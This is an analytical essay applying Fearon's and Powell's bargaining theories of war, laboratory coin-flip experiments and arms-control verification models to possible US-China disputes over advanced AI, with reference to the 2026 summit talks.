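# Cheaper substitutes for war in disputes between states with advanced AI

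## Why states fight when a deal would cost less

A substitute for war is a method, less destructive than fighting, that two states agree to use to decide who gets what. Candidates include drawing lots, showing weapons to the rival, going to an arbitrator, staging a contest between champions and simulating the war on a computer. The case for all of them is that war destroys lives, money and often part of what the two sides want, so both should prefer a less destructive way to reach roughly the same result. This applies particularly to the United States and China, which now compete over advanced AI and would lose a great deal by fighting about it.

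### The puzzle

Scholars often treat a war as explained once they have shown that each side expected to gain from it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that this explanation is incomplete. However the fighting ends, both sides would have done better to accept the same result at the start and avoid the losses of war. A theory of war therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching such a deal.

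Fearon modelled war as a costly lottery. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B wins it with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Those values add up to 0.8 rather than 1 because the war destroys 0.2.

The two states could instead divide the prize peacefully. A prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting. B prefers any share above 0.3, so it would accept any division that gives A less than 0.7. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of fighting, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB, so its width is always cA + cB.

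Strength determines where the range lies. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would move up to between 0.7 and 0.9, and A would rather fight than accept a deal at 0.6, which had suited both sides before. The costs of war determine how wide the range is, and Fearon measures them relative to the value of winning. A state that cares a great deal about the prize therefore behaves like a state with low costs, and the range narrows. A war between nuclear powers over AI would be ruinous, which widens the range, but leaders may also come to think that a lead in AI is worth almost any sacrifice, which would narrow it.

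The result depends on only three assumptions. First, A has some true probability of winning, even if neither side knows it. Second, leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value. Third, the prize can be divided.

The model's omissions are more worrying, at least for anyone who hopes to replace war with something cheaper. It treats each state as a single rational decision-maker, which excludes leaders who misjudge the costs of war through bias and leaders who collect its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon set the second case aside but called it very important in practice. Such leaders have little reason to want a method that reduces costs they don't bear.

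### Three reasons why bargaining fails

Fearon's first reason for war is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Each state knows things that its rival does not about its own forces, plans and willingness to suffer. Private information alone should not cause a war, because both sides could gain by sharing it. But each side also has a motive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so neither believes the other. A landlord and a tenant sometimes go to court over a deposit for the same reason, even though settling would save them both money.

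Suppose, in the running example, that B has quietly improved its army and puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, while A still puts its own at 0.6. B will now fight if offered less than 0.55, and A will still fight if offered less than 0.5. Together they want 1.05 of a prize worth 1, so no deal satisfies both. In general, mutual optimism rules out a deal when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of the war, which here is 0.2.

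War can also start between states that agree on their chances of winning. Suppose both put A's chance at 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3 of the value of what is in dispute. B would concede up to 0.7 in the first case and up to 0.9 in the second. A can safely demand 0.7, or it can demand 0.9, which B will grant if its costs are high but answer with war if they are low. If war would cost A 0.1, the larger demand yields more on average whenever A thinks B's costs are more likely to be high than low. If A puts the likelihood of high costs at 0.6, for example, demanding 0.9 yields an average of 0.74, and A knowingly accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

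B would gain by overstating how much it can bear in a war. A knows this, so it ignores B's claims. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker or less determined state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its troops, and acts like that make war more likely.

Fearon illustrates the problem with the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once, and the Japanese were better informed. They had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew their own reformed army first-hand. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia, sure of its strength, made no real concession. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by announcing how good its army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and revealing its war plan might have ruined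 the plan. A state that wants to prove what its AI can do may face the same dilemma.

Fearon's second reason is the commitment problem. A deal would benefit both sides, but one of them will later gain by breaking it, and nothing can stop that side from doing so. Saving money is an everyday example, which appears in the lecture slides of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*. Someone sincerely resolves in January to save part of each paycheck, but in June, with the money in hand, would rather spend it. Contracts and courts can often solve the problem between people, but no court has the power to hold states to their word.

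Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each would prefer peace to a gunfight, but neither can trust a truce. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.65, and B only for at least 0.45. These shares add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. Giving A 0.6 and B 0.4 would still leave both better off than open war, but under any split at least one side would gain by a surprise attack. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about that advantage, he found no sign that they thought it made war unavoidable. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of deals both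 sides would accept and make the other obstacles harder to overcome.

A coming shift in power also creates a commitment problem. A state that will soon be stronger cannot bind itself to keep its demands modest later, so its rival may start a preventive war to stop it from becoming stronger. If AI changes the balance of power quickly, this will be the hardest problem for every substitute for war to solve.

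The third reason is that some goods cannot be divided. In the running example, suppose that the whole prize must go to one side. Each side would rather fight than take nothing, and the divisions between 0.5 and 0.7 that would have kept the peace are no longer possible. Fearon's historical example is the Spanish throne. Only one prince could hold it, and the dispute over it led to the Franco-Prussian War.

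Fearon found indivisibility less convincing than the other reasons. The sister who keeps the piano can pay the other for her half, and states can make similar payments. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Fearon suspected that when states reject such solutions, the cause is usually domestic politics and not the good itself. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later argued that indivisibility is fundamentally a commitment problem.

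### What a substitute has to do

If A and B had the same information and could trust each other's promises, they would settle somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 without a substitute. A substitute is useful only if it removes an obstacle that ordinary bargaining cannot. For example, drawing lots may let the two sides share an indivisible prize in expectation, and a display of weapons may reveal information that words could not. A substitute's verdict is the division it produces. Any candidate substitute has to pass three tests.

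1. Does the verdict track what war would have decided? In the example, the substitute has to give A between 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A weighted draw that awards A the prize six times in ten passes. A chess match that A would win one time in five does not, because A would do better on the battlefield.

2. Will both sides enter? What counts here is each side's own estimate of its strength. A draw at 60 to 40 is worth 0.4 to B. That beats war if B thinks its chance of winning is 0.4, but a B that privately believes in 0.65 values war at 0.55 and will refuse. A state may also stay out because the procedure itself costs too much or would expose its secrets.

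3. Will the loser comply? Suppose that the draw gives everything to A. B now has nothing, but its army is intact, and a war would still be worth 0.3 to it. A verdict is self-enforcing when neither side would gain by overturning it through war, which in the example means a lasting share for A of between 0.5 and 0.7. War has a grim advantage on this point, since it often destroys the loser's means of reopening the question.

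The tests are linked, because a side that expects its rival to ignore an unwelcome verdict has no reason to enter.

### What states with advanced AI might fight over

The most direct cause of war would be a rival's AI programme. Some writers expect that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Others dispute this, but the fear of it might be enough to start a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether a state that saw its rival approaching such a lead would attack with cyber weapons or strike the rival's data centres. They give three reasons it might not: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage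 might not work, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at speed.

Chips are another source of conflict. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of war, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more dangerous. The United States also limits which chips China may buy. It tightened the limits again in November 2026, with measures that cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complains of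 "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. States can easily divide chips and computing power between them, but they may not be able to divide a lasting lead in AI, if such a lead is possible.

To bargain, states need some shared idea of who is stronger, and AI makes that hard to establish. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show which model runs inside or what that model can do. Current methods of measuring AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Covert cyberattacks add to the uncertainty, because a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

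This goes beyond private information in Fearon's sense. His theory assumes that two rational states with the same facts would agree on the odds, so sharing the facts would reveal a deal. He treated disagreement caused by the complexity of war separately, as a limit on human reasoning. With AI, both problems are likely to occur together. Even if a state opened its laboratories completely, analysts on the two sides might still disagree about what its systems would contribute in a war.

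### Where US-China talks on AI stood in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new round of talks on AI safety. Former US officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Talks could reduce private information in this way, but that also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it discloses.

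In September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both steps and put the next round of the dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. These arrangements might prevent an accident from looking like an attack, but they are not substitutes for war because none of them decides who gets what. The closest thing to a substitute is a plan to share methods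 of testing AI models, which Bessent described shortly before the next summit, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rivals who measured AI in the same way would have a better chance of agreeing on its strength.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major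 military operation. Neither government has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

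## Drawing lots at the odds of war

Drawing lots is the simplest substitute for war. In *On Doubtful Causes*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on the law of war, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius listed it with talks and arbitration as one of three ways for independent nations to settle a dispute without fighting. He cited Solomon, who commended lots in the Book of Proverbs.

### The same gamble without the destruction

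Fearon models war as a lottery in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), pointed out that they could hold the same lottery without fighting. Suppose that A and B dispute a territory they cannot share. They agree on a random draw that gives it to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, which are their chances of winning a war. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B because each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Powell calls such a draw a costless lottery.

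The argument holds however the war is fought. Any war gives A and B each some chance of ending up with the prize, and causes some loss along the way. Drawing lots at the same odds preserves those chances and avoids the loss. As long as both sides would bear some of that loss, both prefer to draw lots.

If a draw is possible, indivisible prizes are no longer a reason for war, because there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon had counted such prizes among the reasons for war, and later scholars gave them more weight, for instance in disputes over sacred places. A draw also works for leaders who like to gamble, whom Fearon's model leaves out. Such a leader might turn down a sure 60 per cent of a territory, but a draw offers the same odds as war without the losses of fighting.

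Powell argues that states do not draw lots because the loser would still have its army and could go to war anyway. He compares them to two firms in a contract dispute. The firms will prefer binding arbitration to a lawsuit if their chances are about the same in both, because arbitration is cheaper. But if the loser can ignore the arbitrator and go to court, the firms gain little from arbitration. Powell concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three rational explanations for war to two, private information and commitment problems.

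Powell deliberately left out private information by assuming that both sides know their odds of winning a war. Drawing lots doesn't reveal those odds, and states have the same motive to exaggerate their strength when bargaining over the odds of a draw as over a border. A draw therefore helps only states that already roughly agree on who is stronger.

### When the loser will accept the result

Powell's commitment problem can be stated as a condition on the verdict. Let x be the share that the verdict gives A, p A's chance of winning a war, and a and b the costs of war to A and B. The verdict is self-enforcing only if x lies within the bargaining range:

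p − a ≤ x ≤ p + b

The range has to contain the actual result of the draw, not just the average. Before the draw, A prefers it to war because it expects 0.6 from the draw and 0.5 from war. Afterwards, A has either everything or nothing, and nothing is worse than the 0.5 it expects from war.

If A loses the draw, x = 0, and A will keep the peace only if p − a is zero or less, which means that war would have to cost it at least 0.6. If B loses, x = 1, and B will keep the peace only if war would cost it at least 0.4. Nobody knows beforehand who will lose, so a winner-takes-all draw is safe only if both conditions hold, which requires the total cost of war to be at least as large as the whole prize.

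In the running example, war lowers each side's payoff by only 0.1, so whoever loses the draw will fight. The draw therefore doesn't prevent war, and both sides can work this out in advance. Changing the odds of the draw would not help, because they affect only how often each side loses, not what the loser does next.

Both sides would have reason to accept the result of a draw between milder outcomes. They could toss a coin to decide whether A gets 0.5 or 0.7, and neither would gain by overturning the result. That might end a deadlock over which side a compromise should favor, but it works only if the prize can be divided or the winner compensates the loser. If A won the whole territory, it would have to pay B at least 0.3, and if B won, it would have to pay A at least 0.5. The payments would have to be spread over time and stop if the loser attacked, because a loser that had already received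 all the money could still go to war.

### Ruinous wars and prizes that bring power

The condition becomes easier to meet as war becomes more destructive. Suppose that a conventional war would cost each side 0.1, as before, but also carries a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear exchange that would cost each side five times the value of the prize. The expected cost of war is then 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for each side. Either side would now accept losing a winner-takes-all draw, though A only just. If the risk of a nuclear exchange were 5 per cent, the expected cost would be 0.35, and either side would rather fight than accept a total loss. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent but leaders came to value the prize twice as much, the cost of 0.6 would count as 0.3, and the loser would again prefer to fight.

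When war would be ruinous, nearly every division is self-enforcing, including the existing one, which makes it harder to persuade states to draw lots. If A holds a territory and B would never go to war over it, A has no reason to stake it on a draw. Grotius thought this was right as well as likely, and held in *On Doubtful Causes* that where two claims are equal, the side in possession should keep what it has. A draw makes more sense for something that neither side holds yet, or in a crisis that both sides fear they can't control.

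The calculation so far also assumes that A's chance of winning a war stays the same whoever gets the prize. Some prizes change it, and Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967. Suppose the disputed territory is high ground, and holding it would raise A's chance of winning any later war from 0.6 to 0.8. In a later dispute over another prize of the same size, the least B could insist on would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. If B loses the draw, it therefore gives up the territory and part of whatever the two states dispute next. B has a strong reason to fight before it hands the territory over, while its chance of winning is still 0.4, so the prospect of a war that would cost it 0.4 may no longer be enough to make it comply.

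Fearon showed in later work, which Powell discusses, that states can sometimes transfer territory that is a source of military power peacefully in small steps, because each step shifts the balance of power only slightly. Powell added that war can follow if a single piece, such as a mountain pass or a river line, shifts the balance a great deal. A winner-takes-all draw transfers everything at once, so it is a bad way to allocate a source of military power. A lasting lead in AI, if one is possible, would be hard to divide, which makes a draw look attractive. But it would also be a source of military power, so the loser would have unusually good reasons to reject the result.

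### A coin flip that bound both players

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people will accept a coin flip instead of a contest. *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013) reports an experiment in which 180 students at a private American university competed in pairs for a prize of 100 experimental francs, worth $4. Each player spent up to 100 francs on lottery tickets, one of which won the prize, and the stronger player received more tickets per franc. If both players spent the same amount, the stronger player had a 60 per cent chance of winning in the near-equal pairs, the same as A's chance in the running example, and an 80 per cent chance in the unequal pairs.

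In half the sessions, the players could first choose to flip a fair coin for the prize. If both agreed, the computer awarded the prize to the winner and the round ended. If either refused, they went on to the contest. Each session had 30 rounds, and halfway through the players swapped roles and changed partners.

A fair coin flip is worth 50 francs to each player. In a near-equal pair, players who want to maximise their earnings should each bid 24, which leaves the stronger with 36 on average and the weaker with 16. Both gain from the coin flip, so in theory they should never fight. In an unequal pair, each should bid 16, which leaves the stronger with 64 on average and the weaker with 4. The stronger player would lose 14 by agreeing to flip, so in theory these pairs should always fight. More generally, the stronger player should accept a fair coin flip only if that player's chance of winning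 the contest is below about 71 per cent.

The students fought in 40 per cent of rounds in the near-equal pairs and 63 per cent in the unequal ones. Theory also predicts more fighting in unequal pairs, but by a much larger margin. The stronger players caused most of the contests. They refused the coin 33 per cent of the time in near-equal pairs and 60 per cent in unequal ones, compared with 13 and 6 per cent for the weaker players.

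The coin still saved a lot of money. Near-equal pairs kept an average of 76 francs of each prize, net of their bids, when they had the coin and 45 when they did not. For unequal pairs the figures were 76 and 55. Nearly all the saving came from avoided contests, because players who did fight bid about as much as before.

Kimbrough and colleagues doubt that strong players spared weak ones out of fairness. Fairness would have reduced fighting in both kinds of pair, but near-equal pairs fought more than they should have. Spite would have increased fighting in both, but unequal pairs fought less than they should have. Simple mistakes fit the results better, because when the right amount of fighting is none or all, every error moves the average towards the middle. The stronger player also had little reason to be careful, since a wrong choice cost only 14 francs on average, or 56 cents, and only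 four of the 30 rounds counted for payment. In the unequal pairs, the stronger players refused the coin more often as the session went on. They seem to have been learning to use their advantage, and I expect a powerful state would learn this faster.

Powell's costless lottery would have used a weighted coin. A draw at 80 to 20 is worth 80 francs to the stronger player and 20 to the weaker, compared with 64 and 4 from the contest. Kimbrough and colleagues note that such a coin exists for every costly conflict, but they tested only a fair one. They also conjecture that the Greek city-states used the oracle at Delphi like a coin while they were roughly equal in strength, and stopped needing it for politics once Greece became a unified empire. Their example of a dispute between Athens and Sparta is hypothetical.

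### A coin flip that the loser could ignore

The computer in that experiment solved the commitment problem by enforcing the result. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, removed that enforcement. They paired 198 students, who kept the same partner for all 30 rounds and had equal strength in the contest. The prize was again 100 francs, now worth $1. After a coin flip, either player could reject the result and force a contest.

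Equal players should each bid 25 in the contest, which leaves each with 25 on average. The loser of the flip gets nothing by accepting the result and an average of 25 by fighting, so a loser who cared only about the money in that round would always reject it. Under the condition above, any share between 0.25 and 0.75 would be self-enforcing, but a coin flip can only produce a share of 0 or 1.

The experiment had three versions, and each student played only one. The results below cover rounds 5 to 29, because behaviour was unsettled in the early rounds and changed again at the end.

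| How the flip came about | Rounds with a flip | Losers who accepted | Rounds without a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic and free | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Both players had to choose it, free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Both players had to choose it, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

More than half of the losers accepted a result that they could have overturned at a profit, probably because they would meet the same partner again. Two players who always accept the coin flip earn 50 francs a round on average, twice what they should expect from fighting, so a loser could accept one bad flip to preserve the arrangement.

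Choosing the flip freely made almost no difference to whether losers accepted the result, which counts against the idea that people respect a procedure simply because they chose it. Paying for the flip did make losers more likely to accept the result. Kimbrough and colleagues think the payment worked as a signal, since a player who planned to reject a bad result had little reason to spend 5 francs on the flip. But the fee also kept most pairs from using the coin, and they fought far more often. An entry fee for states might likewise improve compliance among the few that enter but increase conflict overall.

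In the version with a fee, five pairs never flipped the coin in those rounds but bid so little in their contests that they earned more than they could have by flipping it. Kimbrough and Sheremeta saw something similar in an experiment where one player could pay the other to avoid a contest. Avoided contests accounted for 87 per cent of the gains when the offers were binding and 39 per cent when they were not. In the non-binding case, the rest came from players who still fought but spent less.

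### From students to states

These experiments can show whether the reasoning works in a simple setting. People do accept a random draw in place of a contest, more readily when they are closely matched, and some losers comply without enforcement. The rates are a poor guide to how governments would behave, because the students knew the exact odds of the contest, which rival states do not, and nobody could lose more than a few dollars.

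The biggest difference is that a student who lost one flip could expect to win about half of the later ones, and winning a round made nobody stronger in the next, whereas a war can weaken a rival for decades. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, studied contests in which open conflict changes the two sides' later positions, and found that subjects fought more as the future became more important. Concern for the future can therefore support drawing lots between rivals who will meet again on the same terms, but undermine it when a victory would settle matters permanently, as it would in a contest for a decisive strategic advantage.

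High stakes may also make people unwilling to use chance at all. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) told 119 Dutch undergraduates about a hospital with one free intensive care place and two accident victims, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 who had caused the crash. Of the students asked to judge the arguments for saving each victim, 59 per cent considered them equally strong, but only 17 per cent of those asked to choose what to do would flip a coin. In a second experiment that asked what would be fair, 36 per cent supported the coin, well below the 76 per cent who thought the arguments equal.

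The students in that study were deciding for others, as a government that agreed to draw lots would be deciding for its citizens. If it lost, it would have to explain to them, and to an undefeated army, why it was giving up a territory because of a random number. Keren and Teigen mention that a coin toss decided the semi-final between Italy and the Soviet Union at the 1968 European football championship. The result was so unpopular that penalty kicks replaced the coin toss.

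## Showing military strength to a rival: theory and arms-control precedents

Rivals can settle a dispute by a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war only if they roughly agree on those chances. If they disagree, each could hold a capability demonstration, which lets the other check for itself what a weapon can do, for example by sending scientists to watch a test. A demonstration doesn't settle the dispute, so it aids bargaining but isn't a complete substitute for war. It may be enough, though, if private information is the only thing preventing a deal.

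### How silence comes to mean weakness

Economists worked out the main argument for disclosure around 1980, partly by studying sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Buyers assume that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide, so every seller except the worst offers proof. Similarly, a rival will assume that a state that doesn't prove its army's strength is hiding weakness, so every state except the weakest has reason to prove it.

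Suppose that A's chance of beating B is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. A knows which, while B considers all three equally likely. War would leave each side 0.1 worse off, so A will keep the peace for a share of at least 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on its type. If A shows nothing, B can guarantee peace by offering 0.7, which leaves B with 0.3. B does better on average by offering 0.5, despite a one-in-three risk of war. The two weaker types accept, leaving B with 0.5, and the strongest fights, leaving B with 0.1, so B averages 0.37. (Offering 0.3 would give B the same average with twice the risk of war.)

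Now suppose A can prove its strength at no cost, and the two split the savings from avoiding war equally once B knows A's strength. A's share then equals its chance of winning, which is the middle of the bargaining range.

1. The strongest A expects 0.7 from war and gets 0.8 by showing its forces, so it shows them.
2. B can now infer that a silent A has a chance of 0.4 or 0.6, and will offer it no more than 0.5. The middle type gets 0.6 by showing its forces, so it shows them too.
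3. Only the weakest type is left. B knows that a silent A is weak, and they settle at 0.4.

Economists call this unravelling. War disappears, and B learns the strength of every type, including the one that would have preferred to hide it.

The argument works only if A keeps some of the savings. If B could make a final offer, it would offer the strongest A only 0.7, the same as A could get by fighting, so A would gain nothing by showing its forces. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such situations, in which one side, if fully informed, would take the whole gain. Disclosure is then hard to predict, and the informed side is sometimes worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

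B must also be confident that a strong A could prove its strength. If A might have no safe or affordable way to do so, B can infer little from its silence. People also reason less consistently than the theory assumes. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, found that laboratory subjects who could pass on information mostly responded to rule changes in the direction that theory predicts, but some did not behave as predicted.

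### When showing a weapon weakens it

Suppose the strongest A owes its advantage to a weapon that works best as a surprise. Once B has seen it, B can prepare, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.65. The bargaining range falls to between 0.55 and 0.75. A can then insist on only about 0.55, and even an equal split of the savings from avoiding war would give it 0.65. A expects 0.7 if it hides the weapon and fights, so it chooses to fight.

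This also means B can no longer infer that a silent A is weak, because it may be the strongest type. If B offered 0.7 to every silent A, weak types would stay silent to collect it. B will therefore offer less at least some of the time, and when B does, the strongest A will fight.

How much weakening is too much depends on the cost of war. Let d be the fall in A's chance of winning when it shows the weapon, and a and b the costs of war to A and B. If the two would split the savings equally, showing the weapon is better for A than hiding it and fighting only if

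d < (a + b) / 2

In the example, d is 0.15 and the limit is 0.1. If each side's loss from war were 0.3, the limit would be 0.3 and A would show the weapon. States that expect a ruinous war can therefore accept revealing more of their secrets.

A strong state may even pretend to be weak. Slantchev (2010) points out in *Feigning Weakness* that a state needs its rival to believe in its strength during a crisis, but benefits in war if the rival underestimates it. Slantchev's 2008 slides motivate the argument with China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. Beijing had warned that it would intervene if American forces advanced into North Korea, but Washington did not believe it. Showing the troops might have made the warning credible, but China moved them in secret and attacked, in the strategist Thomas Schelling's words, "with stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

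One counterargument, from *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022), is that a strong state can prove its strength by deliberately making itself less effective, provided that strong states fight better under the handicap than weak ones do. Giving up a surprise might work as such a signal, but it would not help a state whose strength consists mainly of the surprise.

### Showing strength on agreed conditions

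DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, looked for a way to share information without being exploited. In their main example, one country doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak, or which of two places contains the rival's weak point. A sneak attack on the right place would benefit the first country, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a correct one, so it won't attack if both places are equally likely. Inspectors who measure the rival's strength would also find its weak point, so a strong rival keeps them out. The strong rival then has to fight if the first country isn't confident enough that it is strong. For example, if a strong rival would win with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 from war, a strong rival has to fight whenever the first country puts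 the probability that it is strong below two-thirds.

If the rival could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would, and unravelling would work as before. If it can't, it could make disclosure conditional on the first country committing beforehand to a fair division and to not exploiting the weak point.

The same arrangement would solve the problem of the surprise weapon. B would make a binding promise to give A 0.8 if an inspection confirmed that A's chance of winning was 0.8, and not to use what it learned. A would get 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it expects from war, and B would get 0.2 instead of 0.1. The promise has to be binding because once B has seen the weapon and can prepare for it, war is worth 0.25 to B, so B would rather fight than keep its word and get 0.2.

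DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if players can make their actions and disclosures depend on each other's commitments, they can reach any efficient agreement that each prefers to what it could secure alone, even when they have private information. They describe computer programs that could do this by reading each other's code. Each program discloses its information if the other will, and each occasionally cooperates unconditionally so that they don't wait for each other forever. In the later version of the paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), they acknowledge that no existing human institution or AI system can make the necessary commitments. Between states, conditional disclosure would replace the problem of private information with a commitment problem, which may be no easier to solve.

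### Which secret weapons states choose to show

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes how the United States dealt with this dilemma in the 1960s, when it was tracking Soviet missile submarines. The tracking was highly successful, and American leaders kept it secret because they feared that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter if they found out. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets found countermeasures, as American leaders had feared, and the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

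Green and Long suggest that before revealing a military capability, a government should consider how hard it would be to replace and how easily the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The programme would have been valuable in a war, and the Soviets could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep it secret.

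In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how its air defences had shot down a Korean airliner. The release risked prompting the Soviets to change their communications, but the United States had other ways to listen in, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist such an expensive change.

Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), reaches the same conclusion about long peacetime rivalries. States are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can respond effectively. The article's main evidence comes from Cold War antisubmarine warfare, so the pattern may not hold as well elsewhere. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, also discuss the risk that disclosure will spread the technology.

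If Green and Long are right, states show a biased sample of their weapons. They reveal weapons that they could replace or that a rival would struggle to counter, and they hide irreplaceable ones that a rival could easily counter. The hidden weapons might decide a war, so two states could exchange many demonstrations and still disagree about who would win.

Sometimes a state can show what a weapon does without showing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could prove it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical details of the missile secret. The United States seems to have done something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. According to Green and Long, it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them false information about the technology. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth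 aircraft.

That may have helped to deter the Soviet Union, but it is a poor model for two states trying to agree on their strength. A rival will discount displays that it knows may contain false information. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* openly recommends choosing what to reveal so that adversaries waste resources on the wrong weapons. Even honest displays can mislead. Holmes recalls that the strategist Edward Luttwak observed that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennae crowded on deck, looked more impressive than American ships that carried better weapons inside their hulls.

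### Why inspectors may see too much

Arms control raises a related problem, because a state has to let its rival check that it is keeping to a limit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from a puzzle much like Fearon's, which is that states rarely agree to preserve the balance of power even though doing so would cost less than an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would also learn things that are useful in an attack. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the refusals, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

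In their model, A monitors B, which may secretly develop a new weapon. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, B will keep to a deal only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves, which is the most A can offer B as a reward for complying. G is what B would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. If λ is 0.2, S is 0.5, G is 2 and k is 0.1, A needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detection.

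However, inspections of B also improve A's prospects in a war, and beyond some point A would rather attack than keep the deal. If A reaches that point when inspections give it a 40 per cent chance of detecting cheating, no deal is possible, because a deal requires at least a 50 per cent chance. If A reaches it at 70 per cent, inspections with a chance of detection between 50 and 70 per cent will work. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections reveal only whether B is complying, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

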